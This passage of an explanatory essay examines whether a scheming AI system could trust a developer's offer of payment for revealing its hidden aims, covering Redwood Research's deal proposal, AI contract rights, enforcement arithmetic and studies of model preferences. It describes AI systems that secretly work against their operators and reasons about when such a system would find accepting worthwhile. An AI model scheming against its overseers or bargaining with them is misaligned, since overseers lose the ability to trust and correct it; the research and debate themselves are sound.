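However, a dishonest developer that wants to profit from the large promise has good reason to keep the small ones. If it would always keep them, a record of kept small promises is equally likely whether the developer is honest or not, so the system's credence that the developer is honest stays at 0.1. The developer may also supply much of the system's evidence, since it chooses training data and can write the text the system reads. A description of kept promises could therefore be part of a test.

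### Making the promise believable

Some AI safety researchers want to actually make such offers. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris published Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A *schemer* is an AI system that secretly works against the people who run it. As Shlegeris explains in *Linkpost* (2025), a system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal, but an earlier and weaker one might have no better option than to reveal its aims and cooperate in return for payment. The proposal opens with a scenario set in March 2028, in which a company's safety team has no idea whether its latest model is scheming, so the company and the model both have trouble judging each other.

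A promise is more believable if someone can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that without such rights, humans and misaligned AI systems would be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They think a right not to be harmed would do little to change this, but that contracts could, because they let both sides gain from continuing to deal with each other.

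A promise to an AI system can be enforced even if the system never sees the payment. Suppose a developer would save $1 million by breaking its promise, but a court would make it pay $5 million if anyone proved the breach. Breaking the promise costs more than it saves, on average, if the chance of proof is above one in five. An auditor could make proof that likely, even by checking long after the system has stopped running. The system would have to trust that the court and the auditor will still exist, and that legislators will not have changed the law.

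A contract can raise the probability that the developer would keep a real promise, but c also depends on the probability that the offer is real. A contract does little to raise that second probability if the system can read only what its developer shows it, because the system can't tell a forged contract from a real one. Suppose the system gives a 0.6 probability that the offer is real. If a contract raises the probability that the developer would keep a real promise from 0.4 to 0.9, c rises from 0.24 to 0.54 and the system should accept. But if the system gives only a 0.2 probability that the offer is real, even a contract that made the developer certain to keep a real promise could not raise c above 0.2.

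Nardo (2025) doubts that giving AI systems legal rights is desirable or feasible. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* lists several open problems, including how to verify that both sides comply and what compensation would be appropriate. It also lists earlier work, including Lukas Finnveden's *Making misaligned AI have better interactions with other actors* (January 2024).

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon over trying to make people's long-term commitments more credible. If the system can confirm payment while it is still running, each completed deal gives it evidence that the next one will be honored. This does not help if the system only wants rewards in the distant future. The developer could pay in advance, but would then have to trust the system to do its part.

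### Does the system want anything?

The threshold of 0.3 is meaningful only if the system has preferences for the numbers to represent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models do. Besides finding that these models choose consistently, they could estimate an outcome's utility from a large model's internal activity, while for small models the estimates were hardly better than chance. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

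These are still answers to hypothetical questions about burning paintings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and found that the preferences did not act as incentives. A ranking that predicts nearly all of a model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to what would motivate it.

It is also unclear whose preferences these are. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities correlated at only 0.13, so a developer would need to know which set a promise should satisfy. A model's beliefs can also vary between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, stating a probability each time. About half the variation in their answers depended on which line of reasoning they had followed, so one run might put c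 above 0.3 and another below it.

Developers can also change an AI system's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to agree with the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A system evaluating a developer's promise would have to take into account that the developer might replace its present preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

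Smolin and Wilder discuss a philosophical view on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. Their evidence suggests that the strongest models come close to having beliefs in this sense. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. To test how a system treats promises, researchers could vary the evidence that an offer is real and see whether the system switches from refusing to accepting near the threshold that its other choices imply. A system that accepts at every level of evidence may only be continuing a familiar kind of story in which the machine takes the deal.
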